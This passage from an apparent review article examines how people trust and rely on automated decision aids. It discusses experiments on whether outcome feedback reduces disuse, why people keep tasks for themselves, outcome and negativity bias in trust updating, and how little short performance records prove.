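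The researchers also told all participants at the start that cognitive ability was a good predictor of performance, conscientiousness a moderate one and the interview a weak one. They acknowledge that this may have led all the groups to weigh the scores similarly, which would leave less for feedback to change.

The feedback may also have been hard to learn from. The researchers simulated each candidate's eventual performance by combining the three scores and adding a large random error. By a rough calculation, if the formula used the same weights as the simulation, it would miss by more than 16 percentage points about half the time when it predicted 50%. Participants who saw the formula's misses therefore saw many large ones, and would have had to average them over many decisions to notice that the formula's predictions were usually closer than their own.

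The researchers asked about trust in the formula only before the task began, so it is unclear whether these professionals knew that the formula was better and rejected it (an intent error) or never reached that conclusion (an appraisal error). The experiment is stronger evidence that accurate feedback can fail to change behaviour than that people knowingly keep control.

### Why people might keep the task for themselves

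The written explanations in the coupon experiments show people's motives more directly. In one experiment, only 23% of participants justified relying on themselves by saying that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, which is the kind of reason that feedback should be able to address.

Others felt they ought to rely on themselves. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed more "fair", and another thought earnings should depend on how well they themselves had done. Such a person can accept that the aid is better and still not want to be paid for its performance. Of the students working with a human aid, 24 of 55 gave such a reason, compared with 9 of 54 working with a machine. A sense of obligation may help explain why people rely on themselves in general, but it can't explain why they underused machine aids more than human ones, because it was less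 common among those with machine aids.

People may also rely on themselves because they want control. Among students who had learned that they and the detector made about the same number of errors, 71% explained their choice by saying that they would not earn more by relying on the detector. They were right, so this was not disuse, but their reason doesn't explain why they preferred their own decisions to equally good ones. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on themselves gave the students an illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, though the students are not reported to have said this.

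People may also keep the mode they started with, and this inertia could look like a desire for control. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, operators who had put part of the plant under manual or automatic control seldom switched it during that session, even after a fault.

*Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides better evidence that control matters. It reports that people will use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. If people mainly want a say in the result, a designer could let them make small adjustments to the machine's answer, with little loss of accuracy. This would do less for people who feel they should earn the result on their own.

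Responsibility could lead people to rely on an aid either less or more. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people who haven't been told who is responsible for the decision treat the aid as a teammate, and so keep doing part of the job themselves. But Dzindolet and colleagues point out that people in groups often make less effort when they feel the group can manage without them, which psychologists call social loafing. A person who felt this way about a reliable aid would leave too much to it.

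The same framework predicts that when people care more about the result, they should put more effort into the task and use the automation less, which makes disuse more likely. If so, a surgeon or a pilot might be less willing to hand over a task than a student playing for coupons. But higher stakes also give people a stronger reason to choose whichever partner is better. The coupon experiments used a small, fixed reward, so we can't tell from them which influence would be stronger.

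People may also dislike machine errors in particular. Thiele and colleagues cite a 2013 study by van Dongen and van Maanen in which people blamed their own errors on circumstances they couldn't control and an aid's errors on lasting faults. Someone who reasons this way can see that they made 40 errors and the aid 20, and still expect to do better next time while the aid does no better. This would be an appraisal error that persists despite accurate feedback, and another reason not to assume that everyone who ignores the scores has accepted them.

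The evidence that people especially dislike machines is mixed, however. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants underused both. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has produced evidence against the idea that people expect machines to be perfect. A general reluctance to replace one's own judgement with someone else's fits these results better than a prejudice against machines. It also fits the comments of some of the students in Sydney, who said they wanted to compete against the algorithm.

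### Where feedback did reduce disuse

The coupon experiments also provide some support for feedback. In 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce used the same task to test feedback showing that the detector was better than the student. Some students received it after each photograph, some after all 200, and some at both times. According to the 2001 report, the feedback reduced disuse. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, even in the setting that provides the best evidence for intent errors. The fact that 81% relied on themselves after feedback does not mean that feedback has no effect.

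People don't always insist on their own judgement. In another version of the task, the students saw the detector's verdict before they answered, and the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students made errors on 27% of the photographs that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more prone to rely on the detector too much (misuse) than too little (disuse).

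The gap between 27% and 13% is weak evidence of misuse, because even a student who relied sensibly on the detector would do worse when it was wrong. A more worrying result is that the students did not rely more on the better detectors. The researchers told them only early in the experiment how reliable the detector was, and suggest that feedback after every photograph might have changed this.

Together with the coupon results, this suggests that the form of the choice matters. People may use the verdict as a shortcut when they see it first, but they seem much less willing to let the machine's answers count when they have already given 200 answers of their own and must decide whether to give them up. The two versions also differed in how the researchers measured reliance, so the contrast can't be attributed to the order of events alone.

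Reducing intent errors would take something other than feedback, such as training in how an optimal decision-maker would choose between working alone and using the aid. To find out how much each remedy contributes, an experimenter could give four groups feedback, training, both or neither, and count how many people in each group still passed up the better option. But trained people might pick the aid because they had worked out from the training which choice the experimenter considered correct.

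## The view that feedback can mislead people about their partner

People can learn the wrong lesson about their partner from accurate feedback. Feedback such as "You were wrong" describes a result, which depends on luck, the difficulty of the case and how the person used the advice, as well as on how good the advice was. If an inspector loses trust in a 90% accurate aid after seeing one of the errors expected at that rate, accurate feedback has made their judgement of the aid worse.

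### How trust changes after each result

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with 75 adults and a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they picked the one they had seen before, rated their confidence, saw which picture an algorithm suggested, and chose again. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

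After each final choice, participants saw whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the algorithm on a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Because each pair had only two pictures, participants could always work out whether the algorithm had been right. The researchers compared each rating with the one before it:

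| First answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

All six changes differed significantly from zero, with effects of 0.85 to 1.48 standard deviations. The other two combinations, in which someone abandoned an answer that the algorithm had also given, were too rare to analyse.

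The table gives some evidence of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision or a piece of advice by how things turned out. When participants had first chosen correctly and the algorithm then made a wrong suggestion, their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 points if they switched and got the pair wrong (p = 0.01, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations), although the suggestion was equally wrong in both cases. When the suggestion was right, the final result made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.29). Yang and colleagues suggest that participants protected their self-esteem by giving the algorithm too little credit when its advice saved them from a mistake, but they did not test this.

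The comparison is weaker because participants chose whether to switch. They may have switched when they trusted the algorithm more, so their trust had more room to drop when it made a mistake.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by assigning outcomes at random. In this repeat of a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 692 people read about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Some participants read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the physician's decision to operate at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

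These effects are large, at 1.1 and 0.77 standard deviations. Even people who said the outcome should not count showed an effect of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error. But the average rating stayed above zero after a failure, so participants still tended to think the decision was right. They were also judging people's decisions, and may treat a machine's advice differently.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which people judge something by comparing it with whatever is next to it, in this case the participant's own first answer. A correct suggestion that led to a correct final answer raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant had first been wrong, but by only 1.2 if they had been right (p < 0.001, effect size 0.53). A wrong suggestion that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right and by 4.2 if they had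 been wrong, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07, effect size 0.24).

If trust should reflect the algorithm's accuracy, the contrast effect is a mistake, since a correct suggestion is correct whatever the user thought first. The effect is easier to defend as a guide to reliance, because an aid that is right where its user is wrong is more useful than one that repeats what the user already knows.

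The differences due to outcome and contrast were also small, at about one point on a 100-point scale. By the end of the experiment, average trust was 57 for the algorithm that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% algorithm and 82 for the 90% one. Ratings varied a lot within each group, but on average participants trusted the more accurate algorithms more.

### Whether failures count for too much

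In the table, a failure reduced trust by about three times as much as a success increased it. When the participant's first and final answers were both wrong, trust changed by −4.2 after a failure and +1.6 after a success. When both answers were right, the changes were −3.7 and +1.2. The decreases were larger than the increases by 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations, respectively. Many researchers call this negativity bias, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists it as one of three basic properties of how trust changes. Earlier experiments had found it when failures were rare, such as two pump faults in 50 trials of Lee and Moray's simulated plant. Yang and colleagues found it even with 12 failures in 40 trials.

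However, an unbiased person would also react more strongly to failures when they are less common than successes. Suppose that someone estimates an aid's accuracy at m, and that this estimate carries as much weight as n past observations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

change after a success = (1 − m)/(n + 1),

change after a failure = −m/(n + 1).

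If a person thinks that the aid is right a fraction m of the time, a failure should change their trust m/(1 − m) times as much as a success. For someone who thinks that the aid is right 75% of the time, a failure should count three times as much, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed. At 96%, the rate implied by two faults in 50 trials, it should count 24 times as much. If successes and failures changed trust by equal amounts, trust in an aid that was right 80% of the time would keep rising to the top of the scale.

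A better test of bias is whether people give each failure more weight than this formula does. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, estimated such weights for 130 people. Participants looked for intruders in drone photographs while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target. At the start of each of the 100 trials, a detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time signaled "Danger" or "Clear". After each trial, participants saw whether they and the detector had been correct, then rated their trust.

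On average, participants gave failures more weight than successes (2.57 against 1.64), which suggests a bias. The imbalance came mainly from 25 "disbelievers", for whom the weights were 6.48 and 0.43. The 91 participants classed as "Bayesian decision makers" gave failures slightly less weight than successes (1.88 against 2.21), so the average describes most participants poorly. The researchers had sorted people partly by how much they trusted the detector, so it is unsurprising that the least trusting group gave failures more weight.

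Some people react too little to feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Part of this gap may come from how people report their beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people may change their minds slightly without changing the number they give.

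The same 240 people carried their beliefs about the system from one task to the next, although it was not equally accurate on each. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next three to four points higher. Accurate feedback about a system's grammar could therefore mislead people about the quality of its travel advice.

### How little a short record proves

Even someone who weighs every result correctly can be misled if there are too few results. An aid with an error rate of e has a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ of getting n independent cases right in a row. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, known as the 95% upper bound:

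e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Correct answers in a row | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A user who has seen an aid give five correct answers and no mistakes may feel that it is reliable, but it could still be wrong almost half the time.

Comparing two partners takes even more evidence. The number of observations needed of each is roughly

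n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are their true accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test. For partners that are right 80% and 90% of the time, n comes to about 200. After only 20 observations of each, the worse partner has about a one in four chance of doing as well as the better one or beating it.

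Two sets of experiments show how strongly people respond to feedback on 20 cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 cases, they saw how many they and the model had each got right. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, this feedback affected how often they followed the model afterwards, even though they had also seen the model's accuracy on a large data set.

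*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the two kinds of information, using the same task with 1,224 people. The stated accuracy from the large data set was either 60% or 90%, and the model's score on the first 20 cases was either 55% or 95%. Everyone then saw the same predictions for another 20 cases. The score on the first 20 affected how often people switched to the model's answer much more than the stated accuracy did (0.75 standard deviations against 0.19). Rechkemmer and Yin call this over-reliance on a small sample and suggest that it may be irrational.

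Their participants had some reason to believe the score from the smaller sample. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 typical cases right only about once in 17,000 attempts. People who saw a score of 55% could therefore reasonably conclude that the 90% figure did not apply to the cases in front of them. The two scores also differed more than the stated accuracies did, which would make the scores' effect larger.

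The summary was still misleading, because the researchers had chosen the cases to produce these scores. In the groups where the model scored 55%, it would have looked barely better than the participants, whose first answers were right 54% of the time on average across the experiment. On the next 20 cases, the model was right 80% of the time and the participants' first answers 63%. Participants who had seen the poor score were less willing to follow the model on these cases, where it would have helped them. The same thing could happen by accident in a workplace if an aid's first week included unusually hard cases.

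### Who earned the score

A joint score does not show how much each partner contributed, because many combinations of partners can produce the same score. Suppose an inspector and an aid together get 85% of products right. The inspector might be right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, with disagreements settled by tossing a coin. The inspector might instead be right 85% of the time and ignore the aid, or might not look at the products and just follow an aid that is right 85% of the time. More data would make the joint score more precise but would not show which of these is true.

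Feedback can mislead people more when one score covers a series of decisions and several advisers. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed how 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players could watch the running scores but saw the final result only at the end of a round.

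Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. But they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the failure and blamed the wrong adviser, so their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Even the final score was a poor measure of the advisers' quality, because the researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easy rounds and well-trained ones in the harder rounds. The experiment had few players and no group that received separate feedback on each adviser, so it provides stronger evidence that feedback can mislead people than of how to prevent this.

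It is also hard to predict which partner people will blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies (1,801 people in total) in which a team made a morally serious mistake and responsibility was unclear. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier work in which people tended to credit good results to both parties but blamed bad ones on only one, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. Someone who blames themselves for an aid's errors is unlikely to rely on it less, although blame for a mistake is not the same as an estimate of skill.

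A record of human corrections has a similar weakness. The rate of corrections depends on three things:

corrections = error rate × share of outputs checked × share of errors noticed.

A correction rate of 2% means that the aid is wrong 2% of the time if an inspector checks every product and notices every error, but 10% of the time if the inspector checks only one product in five. Tesla's counter of miles driven without intervention is ambiguous in the same way, since a long run may reflect a capable car or an inattentive driver. A record with few corrections may also encourage people to check less.

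In Chung and Yang's experiment, the "Bayesian decision makers" accepted 42% of the detector's calls without looking at the photographs. If the detector's errors were spread evenly, they would have let through between 13 and 16 errors unchecked in every 100 trials. They may have had good reason to check less. The disbelievers, who accepted only 18% of calls unchecked, were not significantly better at detection and were worse at keeping the circle on target, so their total score was lower (963 points against 1,082). But when people check less, their not objecting to a call is only weak evidence that the machine was right.

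### Longer records, separate scores and stated uncertainty

Supporters of feedback can reply that these problems come from giving too little of it or the wrong kind. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found initial evidence that people who saw the right answers matched their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds. A summary of many decisions should also reduce outcome bias, because no single result stands out. If the person and the automated partner get separate scores, people don't have to guess who earned a joint score.

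Some evidence suggests that people use separate scores sensibly. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, some participants scored above the model's stated accuracy of 60% on the first 20 cases, but below the 80% that the model scored on them. After seeing the summary, these people switched to the model's answer more often, by 15 percentage points in one group and 11 in another. But everyone in the experiment saw the summary, so some of the increase may have come from practice. In the second experiment, among people who had scored below 55%, those who had first read that the model's accuracy was 90% did not follow it significantly more after learning that it had scored 55%. They may have been too disappointed by the gap between the two figures to notice that the model was still better than they were.

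Chung and Yang gave participants separate feedback, which may help explain why most of them did not give failures too much weight. This is a guess, because no group saw only a joint result. Separate scores did not help the hiring professionals in Thiele and colleagues' experiment, where each outcome contained a large random error.

Yin and colleagues recommend showing how uncertain a score is when it is based on few cases. Instead of "80% correct", a display might read "16 of 20 correct; true accuracy probably between 58% and 92%". With 160 of 200 correct, the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%. Neither they nor Rechkemmer and Yin tested such a display, and people might overlook the extra numbers. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the model also gave a confidence score with each prediction, but after participants had seen the summary, higher confidence did not make them follow the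 model more often.

Long summaries, however, are slow to show change. If an aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, its average over the last 200 decisions will still be about 85% after 50 decisions at the lower level. A shorter summary would show the drop sooner, but it would also show more drops that were only due to chance.

Scoring the person and the machine separately requires measurements that don't depend on how the two worked together. Yin and colleagues suggest asking users to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can see how accurate they are without it. To measure the machine's accuracy, a second inspector could re-examine 200 products chosen at random, whether or not the first inspector had accepted the aid's verdict. If the aid had been wrong on 20 of them, its true error rate would probably be between 7% and 15%.

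## Does feedback change trust, reliance or both?

Feedback could improve people's use of an aid by changing what they think of the aid, what they think of themselves, or only what they do. To tell these apart, researchers have to give feedback to some people and not to others, and measure attitudes and behaviour separately. Wiczorek and Meyer did this with their simulated inspection task. They noted that earlier alarm studies had often included feedback, but nobody had systematically tested whether it helped people use alarms.

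### More correct decisions, but only with the better aid

Wiczorek and Meyer divided the 80 students into four groups of 20 to test two aids, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%, each with and without feedback. All the students first practised alone on 60 products, with feedback. They then sorted another 60 alone, with feedback for only half the students, and rated their confidence in their decisions. Next, they all practised with their aid on 80 products, again with feedback, and rated their trust in it. In the main test, they sorted 200 products with the aid, and only half the students saw whether each decision was right. At the end, they all rated their confidence and trust again.

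The table shows the average sensitivity (d′) in each condition. The percentages assume that students leaned towards neither answer.

| | Better aid: d′ | Better aid: correct | Worse aid: d′ | Worse aid: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone (all groups) | 1.79 | 81% | 1.79 | 81% |
| With the aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% | 1.60 | 79% |
| With the aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% | 1.61 | 79% |
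| Aid alone | 2.6 | 90% | 1.05 | 70% |
| Best possible pair | 2.9 | 93% | 1.9 | 83% |

With the better aid, feedback raised sensitivity from 2.0 to 2.48 (p = 0.009), or about ten more correct decisions in 200. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for the increase. Without feedback, students with this aid did not do significantly better than students working alone.

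The last row of the table uses an approximation from Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. They calculated the best joint performance for many combinations of person and aid, and found that this formula came close to all of them:

d′ of the best pair = √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3 d₁d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the sensitivities of the person and the aid. The subtracted term allows for what is lost when an aid gives only a yes-or-no verdict and not the strength of its evidence.

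By this standard, feedback took students with the better aid somewhat more than halfway from 84% to the best possible 93%. But they still did no better than if they had copied the aid's every verdict without looking at the bars, which would have scored 90%.

Feedback also made the students' d′ scores more alike. Among those with the better aid, the standard deviation was 0.7 without feedback and 0.3 with it. Some students may have worked out how to use the aid during the test even without feedback, in which case feedback mainly helped the others.

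Every student had already seen the results of 140 practice decisions, 80 of them made with the aid, so the experiment shows the benefit of continuing feedback after training rather than of feedback over none at all. People who had never received feedback might have used the better aid less well than the group whose feedback stopped after training.

### Students followed both aids more

To see how feedback produced this benefit, Wiczorek and Meyer measured how strongly students responded to the aid's cues. A student working alone needs one cut-off, a bar length at which they switch from passing products to sorting them out. A student who takes the aid's cues into account will use two, sorting out a product on weaker evidence after a red cue and requiring stronger evidence after a green one. The further apart the two cut-offs are, the more weight the student gives the aid.

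Adding together the average responses to red and green cues gives the following gaps, in units of the spread of the bell curves:

| | No feedback | Feedback | Ideal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Worse aid | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The ideal gap comes from the same reasoning that Meyer and Kuchar use. If an aid is right a fraction p of the time, whichever cue it gives, and its errors are unrelated to the person's, then

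ideal gap = 2 ln(p/(1 − p))/d′,

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity.

Feedback widened the gap by roughly 60% with both aids. The absolute increase was larger with the better aid, but not significantly. Wiczorek and Meyer had predicted that feedback would increase reliance on the better aid and leave reliance on the worse one low or reduce it further. Students may have followed their aid more closely regardless of its quality, so the results don't show that feedback helped them distinguish a good aid from a bad one.

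This is consistent with the finding that feedback improved sensitivity with one aid and not the other, where the difference between the aids was significant (p = 0.02). Paying more attention to an aid that is right 90% of the time leads to many more correct decisions, while doing the same with one that is right 70% of the time leads to few more, or none if the person was already giving it enough weight. The same change in behaviour can therefore help one group but not the other. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in how much feedback changed their behaviour.

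Wiczorek and Meyer regard any use of the worse aid as misuse, because students did worse with it than alone. On average, though, students gave this aid about the right weight. They scored 79%, when they should have scored about 84% if they had also judged the bars as well as before. This gap suggests that the problem was poorer judgment of the bars rather than misuse of the aid.

One possible explanation is that students used the aid haphazardly. A student who copied it on a random fifth of products and ignored it on the rest would score 79%, and their cut-offs would appear to be about 0.65 apart, which is close to the result for the group without feedback. A careful user would instead give the aid a little weight on every product and mostly follow it when the bars were hard to judge. Students may also have grown tired, since the aided test always came last and was more than three times as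 long as the unaided one. These calculations use group averages and assume independent errors, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that telling students to rely less on the worse aid might not have been enough to restore their accuracy.

### Feedback did not raise trust

According to the paper's abstract, feedback increased both trust and performance, but the effect on trust was not significant in the results section. After the main test, students with the better aid rated their trust in it at an average of 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without. For the worse aid, the averages were 2.1 with feedback and 2.4 without. The detailed results are a better guide than the abstract, and in them feedback changed what students did but had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the aid.

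Students noticed how good their aid was. After practising with feedback, they gave the better aid an average trust rating of 3.35 and the worse one 2.53. Trust in the worse aid then fell further during the test. Continued feedback may have had little effect on trust because students had already formed an opinion of the aid during practice.

Feedback raised the confidence of students working with an aid. Those with the better aid rated their confidence at 4.0 with feedback and 3.2 without, and those with the worse aid at 3.3 and 3.0. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected the opposite, because they thought feedback might show students that they were overconfident. However, students may have been rating the aid's contribution as well as their own. In the earlier test without an aid, feedback made almost no difference to confidence (3.45 against 3.40). The practice trials may already have corrected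 some overconfidence in both groups.

These results also count against the rule that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Students rated their trust in the worse aid well below their confidence in their own unaided decisions (2.53 against 3.48). Under the rule, they should have ignored that aid, but they let it influence them. Their trust in the better aid was about equal to their self-confidence, so the rule makes no clear prediction for that aid. These comparisons also assume that a 3 for trust means the same as a 3 for confidence, which is not obvious.

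Correlations avoid the problem of comparing two scales. If the rule holds, students who were more confident when working alone should have followed the aid less. Wiczorek and Meyer found no such relationship, but with 80 students they could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.3.

Trust after practice predicted how much students later relied on green cues, with a correlation of 0.31, but not how they responded to red ones. Even the green-cue correlation may be weak evidence that trust affects reliance, because the calculation appears to combine students from both aid groups, and those with the better aid both trusted it more and relied on it more. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25, even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

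The rule holds better when people have to choose whether to switch the automation on, unlike an inspector whose screen always shows the aid's verdict. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments on this kind of choice, using simulated warehouse management and hostile ship detection. People used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

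### The idea that people try to work as a team

Trust and self-confidence may not explain how students used the aids. Wiczorek and Meyer propose instead that students tried to work with the aid as a team. The experimenters had introduced it as an assistant and had not said who was responsible for what. Students might therefore have felt that they should contribute even when the aid was better, and take some notice of it even when it was worse. They would then use good aids too little and poor aids too much, even if they correctly judged which partner was more accurate.

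Wiczorek and Meyer support this with research on advice between people. In one experiment they describe, even experts accepted about 20% of the advice novices gave them, perhaps because rejecting all of it seemed rude when the adviser meant well. Novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received, even from experts. People also accepted more advice when the task was important, as if to share the responsibility.

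The parallel is suggestive, but Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask students how they saw their role or give some of them sole responsibility for the result. They proposed the explanation after their original hypothesis had failed, so it still needs to be tested. It also doesn't explain why feedback made students follow the better aid more. Perhaps the students still saw themselves as part of a team but gave the aid a larger share of the work when they saw the results.

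Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found a similar pattern but attributed it to overconfidence. Sixty students, also at Tel Aviv University, used the length of rectangles to judge whether they came from a batch of intact or defective products. The batches were hard to tell apart for half of the students (the lengths allowed a d′ of 1) and easier for the other half (2.3). Each student judged 100 rectangles with a weak aid (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (2.3). After each decision, they saw "correct" or "incorrect" and their score.

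Douer and Meyer measured how much of each decision the student contributed:

student's share = H(X|Y)/H(X).

Here X is the student's choice, Y is the aid's verdict and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once the verdict is known. The share is 0 if the student always copies the aid and 1 if the student's choices are independent of the aid's verdicts.

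When the student had the harder task and the aid was strong, the student's ideal share was 12%, but the average was 46%. Feedback after every decision was not enough to make these students rely on the aid as much as they should have. The pair's sensitivity was 2.0, so they would have done better by copying the aid, whose sensitivity was 2.3. In the other three pairings, the student's average share was within 13 percentage points of the ideal.

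Douer and Meyer conclude that the students with the harder task overestimated their own ability, but the questionnaires make this less certain. On a seven-point scale, these students rated their own ability to tell the products apart at 4.5 on average. All the students together rated the strong aid at 5.4 on average, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the aids. If the scales are comparable, the weaker students knew that the strong aid was better than they were and still did much of the task themselves. This would fit both the teamwork explanation and the broader idea of intent errors. But 4.5 may still have been too high for someone who could be right only about 69% of the time, so the ratings don't rule out overconfidence.

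A third possibility is that people generally adjust their cut-offs too little, which would require neither teamwork nor overconfidence. Meyer and Kuchar describe a long series of experiments in which people did this when faults became more common or one kind of mistake became more serious, even when they had no partner. Psychologists call the habit "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the cut-off. The same habit would lead people to give too little weight to a good aid.

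Meyer and Kuchar report, however, that people continued to respond to warnings that had no connection with the state of the system. Sluggish adjustment alone would not explain this, since the correct adjustment to a useless aid is zero. Teamwork could explain it, as could a failure to learn that the warnings were worthless.

If people keep part of the task because they feel obliged to contribute, dividing the work clearly may help more than showing them their scores. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest varying how much of the decision the automation takes over, which would show whether people rely on an aid differently when their responsibilities are explicit.

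### When the aid gets better or worse

Wiczorek and Meyer's aids kept the same accuracy throughout. Real systems can improve with an update or deteriorate when conditions change, and feedback might seem most useful in these cases. Holland and colleagues found that trust did not change as an aid improved or declined. They suspected that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, and that supplying it would probably affect their trust.

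Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, added feedback. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do the same colour-judging task with 300 images. Participants answered only once per image, after seeing the aid's recommendation, and then learned the true answer and whether they had been right. The aid's accuracy again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks. Every ten images, participants rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves.

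Holland and Neyedli found that trust did not change significantly in either group, although they had expected it to follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even in the later blocks, when it was wrong up to half the time. Self-confidence also stayed flat, but participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, more steeply in the group whose aid was getting worse.

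Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust. They base this on the earlier Dalhousie University experiment in which trust fell over the six blocks whether the aid was improving or declining. But the three experiments differed in other ways:

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | When the advice appeared | Trust over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Dalhousie experiment | Mostly psychology students | None | Before the image | Fell in both groups |
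| Holland and colleagues | Online workers | None | After a first answer | Flat in both groups |
| Holland and Neyedli | Online workers | After every image | After the image | Flat in both groups |

Trust stayed flat in both experiments with online workers, although only one gave feedback. The different result in the earlier experiment could be due to feedback, but it could just as well be due to who took part or whether they saw the image before the advice. Holland and Neyedli had no group without feedback, so they could not separate these explanations.

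Their analysis may also have made changes in trust harder to detect. The reported statistics suggest that they treated each person's six block averages as if they came from different people. This would make the difference between the two groups look more certain than it was. It would also count the large differences between individuals as noise, which could hide a modest change within each person.

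Some participants may not have paid much attention. In their 2024 experiment, Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of 139 people because their first answers were little better than guesses. Holland and Neyedli describe no such exclusion, and they did not collect the first answers needed for this check. Someone who agreed with every recommendation and left the trust slider in the same place would show the same flat trust and match the aid's accuracy, as they found.

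### Why accuracy is a poor measure of reliance

Holland and Neyedli take the link between participants' accuracy and the aid's as a sign that people relied on the aid, perhaps too complacently. The link is good evidence that participants used the aid, but it doesn't show whether they changed how much they used it. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and follows the aid on a random half of all images. They will be right 60% of the time when the aid is right 50% of the time, and 85% of the time when the aid is perfect. Their accuracy rises by 25 percentage points without any change in their reliance.

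The steeper relationship in the group with the declining aid fits the idea that these participants followed the aid more often than the other group did. They also trusted it more, so the group with higher trust may also have been the one that relied more on the aid, even though trust did not change over time. To find out whether people in this group gradually stopped following the aid, Holland and Neyedli would have needed to know what each person would have answered without it.

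Holland and colleagues had this information because their participants answered before seeing the advice. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per block as the aid improved, and fell by about three as it declined. Over the whole experiment, the share changed by roughly 10 and 15 points, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50. People therefore adjusted in the right direction without feedback, but not very far. Nobody has yet shown with the same task whether feedback makes them adjust more.

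*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that people using language-model assistants adjusted their reliance to the assistants' past accuracy only when they received feedback.

### Ratings as a substitute for behaviour

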